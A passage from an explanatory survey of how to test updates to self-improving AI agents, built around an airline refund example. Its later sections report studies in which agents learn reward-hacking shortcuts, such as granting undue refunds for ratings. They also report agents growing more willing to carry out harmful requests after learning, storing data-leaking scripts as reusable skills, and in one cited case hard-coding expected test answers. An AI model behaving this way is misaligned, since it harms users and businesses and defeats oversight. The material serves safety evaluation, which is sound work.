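Sun and colleagues address adaptive reuse with REUSE, a method that tests every candidate on the same hidden cases and shows the agent only which candidate was accepted, if any. The agent's 21st proposal can therefore depend on those cases only through the previous 20 decisions.

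For any particular series of 20 decisions, the agent's next proposal would be the same whatever the hidden cases contained, once its development data and random choices are fixed. A test of that proposal is therefore valid. Nobody knows in advance which series will occur, so REUSE divides its error budget among all of them. If the agent makes one proposal per round and at most 3 of the 20 pass, the number of possible histories is

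$$\binom{20}{0} + \binom{20}{1} + \binom{20}{2} + \binom{20}{3} = 1 + 20 + 190 + 1140 = 1351.$$

If any number of proposals could pass, there would be more than a million possible histories. Adaptive reuse therefore requires a much smaller correction when acceptances are rare. Choosing among several candidates requires a larger one. With eight candidates per round, a limit of three acceptances still allows 596,001 histories.

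In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison receives the allowance

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The allowances add up to at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the probability of any false acceptance in the whole run is at most 5%, even though the same cases are reused. This requires that the cases are independent random draws from the tasks of interest, that nobody used them to develop the agent, and that no other information about them reaches the agent.

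A set of 100 cases can't support many decisions under this rule. Suppose the airline tests one candidate per round, using half of each allowance for the test and the other half to estimate the size of the gain. The first update must fix at least eight cases if it breaks none. The 21st update, after three acceptances, must fix at least 29 and break none, although the original agent failed only 30 cases. If updates change the result on 14% of cases, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect at that stage is about 5.3 points with 2,000 cases and 2.4 points with 10,000.

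Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, if the thresholds are too low for the number of decisions, an agent that sees only those decisions can almost certainly force a false acceptance.

The researchers also tested REUSE on a program that classifies land by forest type. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers ran the process 30 times with test sets of two sizes. They counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

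| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run (2,000 cases) | False acceptances in 30 runs (2,000 cases) | True gain, 2,000 cases | True gain, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with a higher score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| Plain 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
| 5% split evenly over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |
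| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 7.19 points |

REUSE avoided false acceptances without losing performance, which is encouraging, but the error budget alone does not easily explain its advantage over the even split. If REUSE tested all eight candidates in each round, its formula would be stricter than the even split after any acceptance, and from the seventh round onwards even if it had accepted nothing. REUSE may have first used development data to select a single candidate, which the theorem allows and which makes the test less strict. The experiment covers only one classification task, with test sets at least 20 times the size of the airline's.

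### Tolerating a share of mistakes

A team that makes hundreds of reversible changes may not mind one mistake if most of its acceptances are good. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. Their method, TRUST, counts an update as bad if it lowers the true success rate by at least a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. If $F$ of the $R$ accepted updates are bad, it aims to ensure that

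$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right] \le q.$$

This allows a looser test after each acceptance, because one mistake among four accepted updates is a smaller share than one mistake on its own. With $q = 30\%$ and 30 rounds, dividing the error budget evenly gives the first test an allowance of 1%, so the update needs an e-value of at least 100. After three acceptances the allowance is 4%, and an e-value of 25 is enough. TRUST also asks a language model to judge how promising each candidate is, and gives the more promising ones a larger share of the budget. If the language model judges badly, the guarantee still holds, but useful updates may fail the test.

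Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two models and five runs for each combination. They set $q$ to 30% and $\varepsilon$ to 10 points. On average, 45.6% of the updates accepted by the higher-score rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. One version of SGM accepted no updates in any run, and another accepted only three in total, so these gates left the agent unchanged for most combinations.

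The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It would allow three in ten accepted updates, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. Updates that lower it by 9 points don't count as mistakes, so small losses can add up, as they can with SEAL. Jean Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this gradual decline in medical software and called it bio-creep.

TRUST also reuses its test cases, and corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when a case has been used before. The correction works only if the team sets an upper limit on how much reuse inflates the scores. Gao and colleagues offer no method for determining that limit from data, so the guarantee depends on an assumption. In one of their test settings, without the correction, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement. The share was 10% with the standard correction and zero with a stronger one, but five runs are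 too few to show which correction is right.

### How many cases a reused test needs

Another approach limits how much damage each accepted update can do. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that repair software. Its system, VALVE, tests each set of proposed skills on the same 50 tasks and accepts the set if the success rate rises by at least 2 points. The paper's theorem also counts possible histories. With enough test cases, it ensures with 95% confidence that no accepted update lowers the true success rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

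The researchers calculated how many test cases this takes for a run with 60 decisions:

| Tolerated loss per update | Up to 3 acceptances | Up to 5 acceptances | Up to 7 acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 235 cases | 324 cases | 396 cases |
| 5 points | 142 cases | 195 cases | 239 cases |
| 10 points | 81 cases | 111 cases | 136 cases |

These figures assume that every accepted update gained at least 5.8 points on the test cases, which is roughly what the researchers observed. Their set of 50 tasks is smaller than any size in the table, so their experiments lack even the 10-point guarantee. The figures also depend on how much results differ between the two versions. Li and colleagues ran each task three times per version, and most tasks showed little or no difference. If the airline runs each case once and 14% of the results change, then for a tolerance of 5 points and seven acceptances,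 the same formula requires about 800 cases instead of 239.

In the experiments, three models each worked through about 1,000 tasks in each of four software projects. By the end, the success rate on 100 separate tasks per project had risen by 14.9 points with VALVE and by 0.9 points with the same system without a gate. The gate increased the average duration of a run from 50.6 to 122.1 hours. For one model and one project, the researchers also varied the number of test tasks. The agent's final success rate was 80.0% with no test, 85.0% with 10 tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. These results come from a single series of runs and don't show that 30 tasks would be enough elsewhere.

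A team can also use the separate tasks to compare the first and last versions. Because these tasks never influence which updates pass, the comparison needs no correction for possible histories. Li and colleagues calculate that 100 such tasks are enough to certify a true gain of at least 12.4 points from a measured gain of 17.2. A team can therefore make many decisions with one reused set, then check their combined effect with a second set. It loses this advantage if it then uses the second set to choose the next updates.

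### What the guarantees promise

These methods protect against different things, even though most of them use a figure of 5%.

| Method | What it limits | Reuse of the same cases | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance that any one useless update passes | Outside the proof | Several false acceptances in a long run |
| SGM | The chance of any false acceptance in the run | Requires new evidence for each candidate | Many useful updates fail |
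| REUSE | The chance of any false acceptance in the run | Covered if the agent sees only decisions | Later updates need very large gains to pass |
| TRUST | The expected share of seriously harmful updates among those accepted | Covered if the assumed limit on inflated scores is right | Any number of smaller losses |
| VALVE's theorem | The chance that any accepted update costs more than the tolerance | Covered if the set is large enough | Losses below the tolerance add up |

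The airline would probably want to limit the chance of any false acceptance in the run for changes to refunds. Limiting the share of mistakes might be enough for changes to the tone of its messages.

None of these guarantees protects against scoring errors. If the airline's verifier marks refunds without a doctor's letter as correct, every method in the table may accept an update that makes such refunds more common, because it raises the measured score. Claims about future requests also require a random sample of requests rather than a handpicked regression suite, and they no longer hold if the requests or the fare conditions change after the team draws the sample.

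### Whether reuse does this much damage in practice

The theory describes the worst case, and evidence suggests that the actual damage is often smaller. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Classifiers scored lower on the new images, but those that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. This suggests that the new images were harder and that the earlier progress was real. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared public and hidden leaderboards in over 100 machine learning competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

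Those results come from human researchers, who usually worked with large test sets. An automated agent can make thousands of proposals in a week and may have only 40 or 100 cases to test them on. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) addresses automated research agents. The idea in its title resembles REUSE's count of histories, because there are only so many short solutions, and each can hold few details of individual test cases. A one-sentence rule about illness is therefore less worrying than a program with 41 memorised answers, like those Codex wrote when it could see the expected results.

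The experiments with automated proposers suggest that reusing a test set does fairly little harm to the final result. In Sun and colleagues' study, the rule that picked the best candidate made 75 false acceptances with 2,000 test cases, but its true gain matched that of REUSE. The reused cases overstated that gain by only 0.43 points after 200 rounds. The plain 5% test made four false acceptances in 30 runs, probably because most bad proposals were clearly worse than the incumbent. The 92% figure, by contrast, assumes that every update has exactly no effect.

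Gao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The higher-score rule gained 23.6 points on average, compared with 24.8 for TRUST, and beat TRUST in two of the six comparisons. VALVE's gate, as the researchers ran it, did not correct for reuse of the test set, but it still produced gains that held up on separate tasks. No run accepted more than seven updates, which limited how closely the agent could adapt to the 50 test tasks.

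However, even when the final average is good, some customers may have used a worse version along the way. Under the higher-score rule, the agents in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell an average of 3.4 to 8.5 points below an earlier peak, depending on the benchmark and model. With TRUST, the average drop was at most 0.3 points. ZayxShawn's weakest model, tested on only 40 problems, did not recover from its bad updates. Test set size and proposal quality probably explain much of the difference between these studies, but no experiment has varied both.

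For most updates, the airline can probably manage with a simple paired test and a clear minimum gain, as long as it accepts only a few updates. It should record every decision made with the sealed set, including rejections, and use other cases to screen out weak candidates first. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the airline's supply of cases grows, with about 200 new illness requests each month. The team can label a random sample of them, use it to replace the sealed set after a few acceptances, and move the old cases into the development set, where the agent may see them.

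## Testing on cases outside the replay set

Refilling the sealed set every month keeps it fresh, but all its cases still come from customers who dealt with earlier versions of the agent. The next version may get a different mix of requests. Statisticians call a difference between test cases and cases in use *distribution shift*, and the guarantees for reused test sets assume there is none.

### What a fixed set leaves out

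Some differences between stored and new cases arise regardless of what the agent learns. If the airline starts selling hotel rooms, customers will bring the agent a type of task that no stored chat contains. The archive may also lack hard cases, such as a group booking across two airlines in which one passenger is sick, because the platform has so far passed them to employees. Stored cases also go out of date. If the airline starts accepting a pharmacist's note in place of a doctor's letter, tests on the old cases will count the right answer as wrong until someone relabels them.

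An update can also cause shift by itself. A healthy customer whose fare requires a letter now gains nothing by claiming to be ill, so hardly any customers in the stored cases do. Under the medical rule, the same claim would get a full refund, and one post on a travel forum could spread the news. Suppose that 4 of the 200 monthly illness claims are false today, and that another 40 healthy customers start claiming illness once the rule is live. A rule that pays every claim would have an error rate of 2% on even a perfect random sample of past claims, but 18% (44 of 240) in use.

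Tang and colleagues state a limit on how much a shift can matter. If the total variation distance between the tested mix and the real one is at most $\rho$, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} \le \text{failure rate in the test} + \rho.$$

In the example, the failure rate rises by exactly $\rho$, which is about 16 percentage points. Nobody can measure $\rho$ before release because it depends on how customers react to the rule.

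The airline can instead work out how many false claims would make the rule lose money. If skipping the letter saves €5 of handling on each of 196 genuine claims, the rule saves €980 a month. There were already four false claims before anyone had heard of the rule. With an average refund of €200, a fifth would bring the cost of false claims to €1,000, which is more than the rule saves.

### From replayed tasks to other abilities

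*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent's improvements carry beyond the tasks that produced them. It tests three self-improving methods on six games. ACE adds entries to its playbook, AHE revises the prompt, the tools and the program around the model, and HyperAgents can rewrite the agent's entire code. The benchmark groups the games by the main ability they require (planning, reasoning or exploration) and tests the agents at five levels.

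| Level | Test cases | Rough equivalent at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Instances from training, replayed | The stored broken-leg chats |
| G1 | New instances of the same difficulty | Next month's ordinary illness requests |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | A sick passenger in a group booking across two airlines |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same ability | Moving a flight instead of cancelling it |
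| G4 | Games that need a different ability | Tracing a lost suitcase |

Three methods and six games make 18 pairs. Scores on replayed instances fell in 8 of them, while scores on new instances of the same difficulty rose in 16. Counting the pairs by both results gives this table:

| | Better on new instances | Worse on new instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Better on replay** | 9 | 1 |
| **Worse on replay** | 7 | 1 |

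A gate that relied on replay would have rejected eight agents, seven of which did better on new instances. It would also have accepted one that did worse, AHE on Farm. Farm is a game about planting and selling crops, where scores compare the agent's profit with that of a reference plan and can exceed 1. AHE's score rose from 0.768 to 1.009 on replayed farms but fell from 1.105 to 1.080 on new ones. On Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, ACE's score fell from 0.239 to 0.193 on replayed boards but rose from 0.134 to 0.316 on new ones.

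Part of this disagreement may come from the way the benchmark measures replay. It compares the agent at the time of the replay with the agent just before its first attempt at that instance, which may have been halfway through training. The other levels compare the final agent with the initial one. An agent can improve over the whole run and still get worse between two points along the way. Some of the drops are also tiny (0.274 to 0.265 in one case), and Xu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so a few of them are probably noise. Only two agents did worse on new instances, which is too few to show whether replay scores have any predictive value, but the results do show that one score can't be used as a substitute for the other.

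Rankings also changed on harder instances. In the maze game Astray, HyperAgents gained the most at the training difficulty (0.400 to 0.520), but its score fell on harder mazes (0.244 to 0.222). AHE gained 0.040 at the training difficulty and 0.156 on the harder mazes. On Farm, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE at the training difficulty and behind it on harder farms. Learning did not cause that reversal, because AHE's initial agent was already far better on the harder farms.

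AHE had the largest drop on the Minecraft tasks, where its score on the harder group fell from 1.000 to 0.600. Astray and the Minecraft game have only five evaluation tasks each, so this drop amounts to two tasks at most.

Transfer between games depended on the direction. All three methods did better on Sweepmine after training on Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules, but slightly worse on Hero after training on Sweepmine. Only HyperAgents was tested across different abilities, and it improved in five of eight directions. A rule about cancellations could therefore help or harm the airline's handling of lost suitcases, and it is hard to guess which from the rule's wording.

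The variety of the training cases also seems to matter. When HyperAgents trained on a single fixed instance of the card game Combat, it scored 0.772 on new instances and 0.507 on harder ones. When it trained on randomly generated instances, it scored 1.433 and 1.314. On Hero, training on the fixed instance gave a slightly higher score at the training difficulty (0.100 compared with 0.085) but lower scores on harder tasks. If most of the airline's 12 source cases are variations of a single broken-leg case, they are a worrying basis for a general rule.

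### Lessons that fix only their own case

A common way to check an update is to rerun the task that prompted it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested how well success in such a rerun predicts success on other tasks. They studied ReasoningBank and two other systems, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness. SkillOpt maintains one written skill and accepts a new version only if it does better on validation tasks, while Evo-Harness compiles guidance from failed runs. They used ten language models and four environments but did not run every model with every system.

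The researchers deliberately made learning hard. Each agent began with an empty memory and learned only from failed runs, without being told whether or how it had failed. It trained on tasks that the same model had already failed all three times it tried. After each update, the agent retried the tasks that had led to it, and the researchers also tested saved versions on separate tasks (134 in ALFWorld and 100 in a corrected release of τ²-bench).

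The updates repaired some of the original failures, at rates that varied with the model, system and environment. Results on the separate tasks hardly improved, and some agents got worse. Extending the run to 800 ALFWorld tasks changed little. SkillOpt has a validation step, which can reject bad lessons but can't supply good ones. This may be why its results on the separate tasks fluctuated less than the others' but also improved little.

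Even the repairs may overstate what the agents learned. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail it four times in a row 41% of the time, and it still has a one-in-five chance of solving it on the next attempt without having learned anything. The airline should therefore give the incumbent the same number of retries before it credits an update with a repair.

Zhao and colleagues also read the stored lessons and traced them to the failed runs. Depending on the system, model and environment, 20% to 35% of the updates they reviewed had lost a condition or were worded with unwarranted certainty. In one case, "go back before a new search" had become "always go back from a results page". Between 23% and 43% contained guidance that could cause further failures, such as advice to give up troubleshooting after three failed explanations even though other repairs remained available.

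Removing incorrect lessons did not solve the problem. The researchers kept only lessons that people had verified as correct and tested them in five combinations of model, system and environment. Repairs of the original tasks improved modestly in all five, but in four of them the final score on separate tasks was no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons remained tied to particular steps and conditions of the original task. Confirming that a lesson is correct therefore does not show that it will help on other tasks.

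In a comparison using one model, learning from successful runs worked considerably better than learning from failures, even when the agent received the verifier's feedback on its failures. However, the successful runs came from easier tasks. The airline's medical rule comes from 12 runs that the verifier marked as successes, so this study doesn't imply that the rule will fail to transfer. The greater risk is that the agent will apply it to cases it shouldn't cover.

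### Selecting on separate cases

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, which rewrites an agent's strategy, skills and procedures after studying one set of tasks, then scores the new text on a separate validation set. RSEA keeps the best version so far, starting with the original agent, and replaces it only with one that scores strictly higher.

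On ALFWorld, the researchers used 30 tasks for learning and validation and 134 for the final test, with five runs per task. RSEA solved 69.3% of the test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the original agent ($p = 0.015$). When they removed the selection on separate tasks, the agent scored 100% on the tasks it had learned from and 33 points lower on the test tasks.

This is strong evidence against judging an update by its own source cases. It is less informative about how much better the selected agent was. A drop of 33 points from 100% leaves about 67%, close to the 69.3% that RSEA reached on ALFWorld with selection. If both figures refer to the same test, the separate cases mainly prevented a large overestimate of performance.

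The evidence that selection can prevent harm is better, but mixed. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no selection gate, did well on ALFWorld (70.7%) but scored only 0.14 on the online-shopping benchmark WebShop, where the original agent scored 0.43. Yet Agent Workflow Memory, which also has no gate, did best on the benchmarks that depend on tools. Nguyen and colleagues call RSEA "monotone-safe" because it never did significantly worse than the original agent on any of the four benchmarks. One benchmark had only 30 test tasks, too few to detect anything but a large loss. On ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, RSEA's score fell by 6.5 points while the overall score rose.

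Testing on separate cases from the same source corresponds to level G1. It would expose a rule that works only for the 12 cases it was learned from, but not one that fails on fares or customers missing from the archive.

### Cases written to break a rule

A team can write the missing cases itself. *Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution* (FGSE), the method that Tang and colleagues propose, turns each lesson into a hypothesis with four parts and then looks for cases that refute it. For the medical rule, the parts might be:

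- **Precondition:** the customer gives a medical reason.
- **Behaviour change:** cancel and refund without asking for documents.
- **Expected effect:** the booking ends up cancelled, the customer receives the amount owed, and no refund goes out without a letter that the fare requires.
- **Verifier:** a program that compares the final booking, refund and letter records with the fare conditions.

Writing the rule this way already shows that the behaviour change conflicts with the expected effect on some fares. FGSE temporarily gives the agent the rule and runs the agent with and without it on 8 intended cases, 16 near-miss cases of four kinds, and 16 archived successes.

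| Kind of near-miss | What it tests | For the medical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Whether the rule goes too far at the edge of its precondition | The customer's cousin is ill |
| Outside the precondition | Whether the rule acts where it shouldn't | A passenger who has had surgery asks for a wheelchair |
| Already solved | Whether the rule spoils similar cases that work | The incumbent asks for a required letter, receives it and pays |
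| Decoy | Whether a resemblance triggers the wrong action | A surgeon cancels because her medical conference has moved |

The default gate accepts the rule if

$$\widehat{G} \ge 0.03, \qquad \widehat{P}_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05, \qquad \widehat{D}_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01.$$

Here $\widehat{G}$ is the average gain on the intended cases. $\widehat{P}_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of near-misses on which the score drops or the expected effect is missing. $\widehat{D}_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on the archived successes, where a gain on one case can't offset a loss on another.

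When there are so few cases and each run either passes or fails, a net gain of one intended case meets the threshold for improvement, while a single near-miss failure or broken success blocks the rule (1/16 is 6.25%). Noise alone could block a rule this way, so doubtful cases need repeat runs.

#### Accept, narrow or reject

FGSE tries once to repair a rule that helps on the intended cases but fails elsewhere. It looks for a narrower precondition that keeps the good cases and excludes the bad ones. It then adds the share of good cases the best such precondition would lose to the share of bad cases it would still let in. If the sum is low, FGSE narrows the rule and tests it again with rebuilt cases. Otherwise it rejects the rule.

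In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule gained 10.4 points on intended cases but failed 3 of 16 near-misses, including requests for a second event. FGSE narrowed it to requests that explicitly change the time of an event when exactly one event matches. The narrower rule passed all 16 near-misses and kept 7.6 points of the gain. FGSE rejected another rule, which told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output, because no narrower precondition separated its good cases from its bad ones.

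Suppose that in the airline's test, the medical rule fixes two of the eight intended cases. It fails five near-misses, four because the fare requires a letter and one because of the cousin, and it breaks two archived successes. The failures have clear features in common, so the team can narrow the precondition to "the customer asks to cancel, a traveller on the booking is ill or injured, and the fare conditions do not require a letter". A program can check the fare conditions, which leaves less for the model to interpret.

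Suppose the narrowed rule fixes one intended case and passes every test in a fresh set. The gate would accept it, but it might still cause trouble. The incumbent may sometimes have asked for letters on the other fares too, which may have discouraged people who weren't ill from making requests. The requests they didn't make are not in the archive, and none of the 40 test cases would reveal them.

### How well the method worked

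Tang and colleagues tested FGSE on web, app, customer-service, memory, coding and mathematics tasks. These are their overall figures with the model DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Method | Near-miss failures | Regression damage | Harmful accepted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| FGSE without near-miss cases | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| FGSE without archived successes | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
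| FGSE with a language model as the judge | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| ACE (learning while working) | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 14.8% | 4.4% | 10.9% |

The last column is the most informative, because the first two measure what FGSE selects for. An accepted update counts as harmful if it lowers scores on held-out cases.

In a separate analysis of 380 proposed updates, FGSE accepted 104. It rejected another 101 that a gate measuring only the gain on the intended cases would have accepted. These 101 updates failed 22.8% of their near-misses on average.

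The overall figures are hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' results for individual benchmarks. For τ-bench's airline tasks, they report near-miss failures of 15.6% and harmful updates of 9.4%. The simple average of harmful updates over all 14 benchmarks is about 7.4%, twice the overall figure. The airline should plan with the higher numbers, at least until someone replicates the study.

The paper's proof also assumes a stricter gate than the one in the experiments, because it requires the upper confidence limits to stay below the thresholds. By the same reasoning as the $3/n$ limit, sixteen near-misses without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%. With three candidate rules and a total error probability of 5%, split evenly among the three measures, the proof's formulas require about 200 near-misses without a failure and nearly 1,400 archived successes without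 a loss. The proof also requires fresh cases after every narrowing.

### Who writes the near-miss cases

FGSE draws its near-misses from archived tasks, variations of the episode behind the rule, and cases that a language model invents. Each source has a weakness. The archive contains only what customers have already asked, and variations of a broken-leg chat will probably differ only in the injury, the destination and the customer's name. If the same model writes the rule and invents the cases, it may overlook the same situations in both, as with any tests that an agent writes for itself.

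FGSE can also miss harmful updates because of how it ranks cases. It ranks a case higher if it is close to the edge of the rule's precondition or similar to the situation that triggered the rule. This works well when only a few cases can be tested. With about eight cases per update, targeted selection exposed roughly twice as many bad updates as random selection. But a rule can also do harm in chats that look nothing like the situation that triggered it. For example, the agent might suggest giving a medical reason when a healthy customer asks how to avoid a cancellation fee. That request would rank low because it doesn't mention illness.

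FGSE also discards every case that its verifier can't score reliably. That is reasonable for an automatic gate, but it excludes cases that depend on judgments such as whether a customer is really ill. The airline should keep a list of discarded cases, because a high pass rate means little if the test left out the hardest questions.

Someone other than the rule's author should therefore write some of the cases. The airline could show the rule, but not the 12 source chats, to a refund clerk, a fraud investigator and an employee who handles complaints, and ask each for requests where following the rule would be wrong. The clerk will probably think of the fares, and the investigator will probably think of the forum post. The team can also add a random sample of recent requests on any subject to look for harm that nobody predicted.

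As with an agent's own tests, the team can test the near-misses on updates it already knows are harmful. If the original medical rule passes, the set needs more cases about fares. A good result shows only that the near-misses catch known kinds of harm, so different people should write the cases and choose the harmful updates.

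## Checking for safety losses that task scores miss

Near-miss cases can show where a particular rule goes wrong. But learning can also make an agent less careful in general, so that it carries out requests it used to refuse or acts where it used to ask first. Its task scores may still rise, because a suite made up of tasks the agent should complete doesn't test whether it refuses or asks when it should.

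### How harmless work can make an agent less careful

Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 chats and rightly refuses a refund in 50 of them. The verifier checks for a cancelled booking and a completed refund, so it marks these 50 chats as failures. A model that learns only from successes will read up to 950 examples of issuing refunds and none of refusing them. The lessons it stores may all be accurate, but they won't cover when to refuse.

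The agent may also learn a shortcut. If customers who get refunds leave high ratings, and the platform counts high ratings as successes, the stored cases will link refunds with success whether or not the airline owed the money.

Retrieval can cause harm even when the lesson is sound. For example, after helping customers with their own trips, the agent may have learned to "send the itinerary to whatever address the customer gives". If a man then asks for his ex-wife's itinerary in nearly the same words, the search returns the same rule, even though the agent should refuse.

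### The first evidence of misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for learning that changes an agent in unintended ways and leads to harmful or otherwise unwanted results. Misevolution can happen without an attacker or deliberate training on harmful examples.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on the repairs in SWE-bench Verified and summarised its strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. These results come from one model, and the strategies also made the prompt longer, which might have affected the results.

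Another experiment tested whether a history of rated actions could teach agents harmful shortcuts. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with such a history followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent had received high ratings for reassuring people, and it then advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases with the histories, and in none without them. The histories therefore clearly caused the behaviour, but the researchers wrote them for this purpose, so the 71.8% doesn't measure how often an agent's own experience would teach it such a shortcut.

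A simulation of 100 service chats addressed that question more directly. The agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its measured safety fell sharply. The researchers used only ten test requests to measure safety, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result closely matches the risk the airline faces, and it suggests that rewarding a single bad decision can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

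Shao and colleagues also describe an agent that wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. The agent later used the same program on medical records, but the program left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Telling the agent in its prompt to treat memories as references and decide independently helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe behaviour in the shortcut cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, but neither figure came near the level without memories. Safety losses from weight updates were no easier to repair. Models trained on tasks they had generated became less safe even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

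### Attack success before and after learning

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested more directly whether harmless experience makes agents less safe. Seven models learned only from harmless tasks, using two of the early systems that store text, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. The researchers then gave the models harmful requests from three benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser. The researchers also used 657 web-related cases from Agent-SafetyBench and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench.

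The table shows attack success, the percentage of these cases in which the agent behaved unsafely, before and after learning with Agent Workflow Memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
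| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the increases could be noise, since the smallest, 1.8 points on Agent-SafetyBench, amounts to about 12 cases. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, even though the models were tested on the same cases and scored by the same judge (GPT-4o).

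With ReasoningBank, the researchers also checked whether the longer prompt was to blame. They removed the memories and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. These are the averages for the five models in that comparison:

| Benchmark | Before learning | With memories | Longer prompt without memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

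This rules out length as the main cause. The control text only restated the instructions, so we can't tell whether memories about something unrelated would have had the same effect.

The researchers also had annotators read cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories were ordinary advice about completing tasks. In one case, the agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a memory about "activating key components such as lighting" and followed the instruction. In another, general advice about doing tasks in sequence helped it plan how to break a window.

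Some of the increase has a different explanation. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly helped the agent produce a correctly formatted plan. Those agents may have become better at completing what they attempted without becoming more willing to do harm. The harm is just as real, but adding refusals to the memory store may not be the right remedy.

Attack success tended to rise further as the agent retrieved more memories at once, even though each memory was harmless. Safety also showed no sign of recovering over time. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55% and stayed there.

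Storing refusals as well can reduce the problem, but it can also make the agent less useful. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agent's experience and controlled what it remembered about them. The agent became less safe when it remembered carrying out the harmful tasks. Storing memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in attack success, even when the store also contained harmful tasks that the agent had carried out. However, the agent then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, probably because it refused some of them. At the airline, an agent with many stored refusals might turn away customers who have the right letter.

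### When a harmful request leaves a skill behind

Some of a deployed agent's experience will come from people who want it to do harm. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent retains from such requests. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and tells the agent to save the script as the standard setup. Many tasks later, another user asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the script that leaks the files.

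Their benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In each episode, three blocks of malicious tasks alternate with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent may update its skills after each block. The researchers then erase everything except the skills and give the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. Any additional harm in that session must come from the skills. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six learning methods, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7.

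The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. It retrieved one in the new session in 19 of them and caused harm in that session in 15. One of those 15 is weak evidence because the agent caused harm in only one task in 75, the same as it did without any learning.

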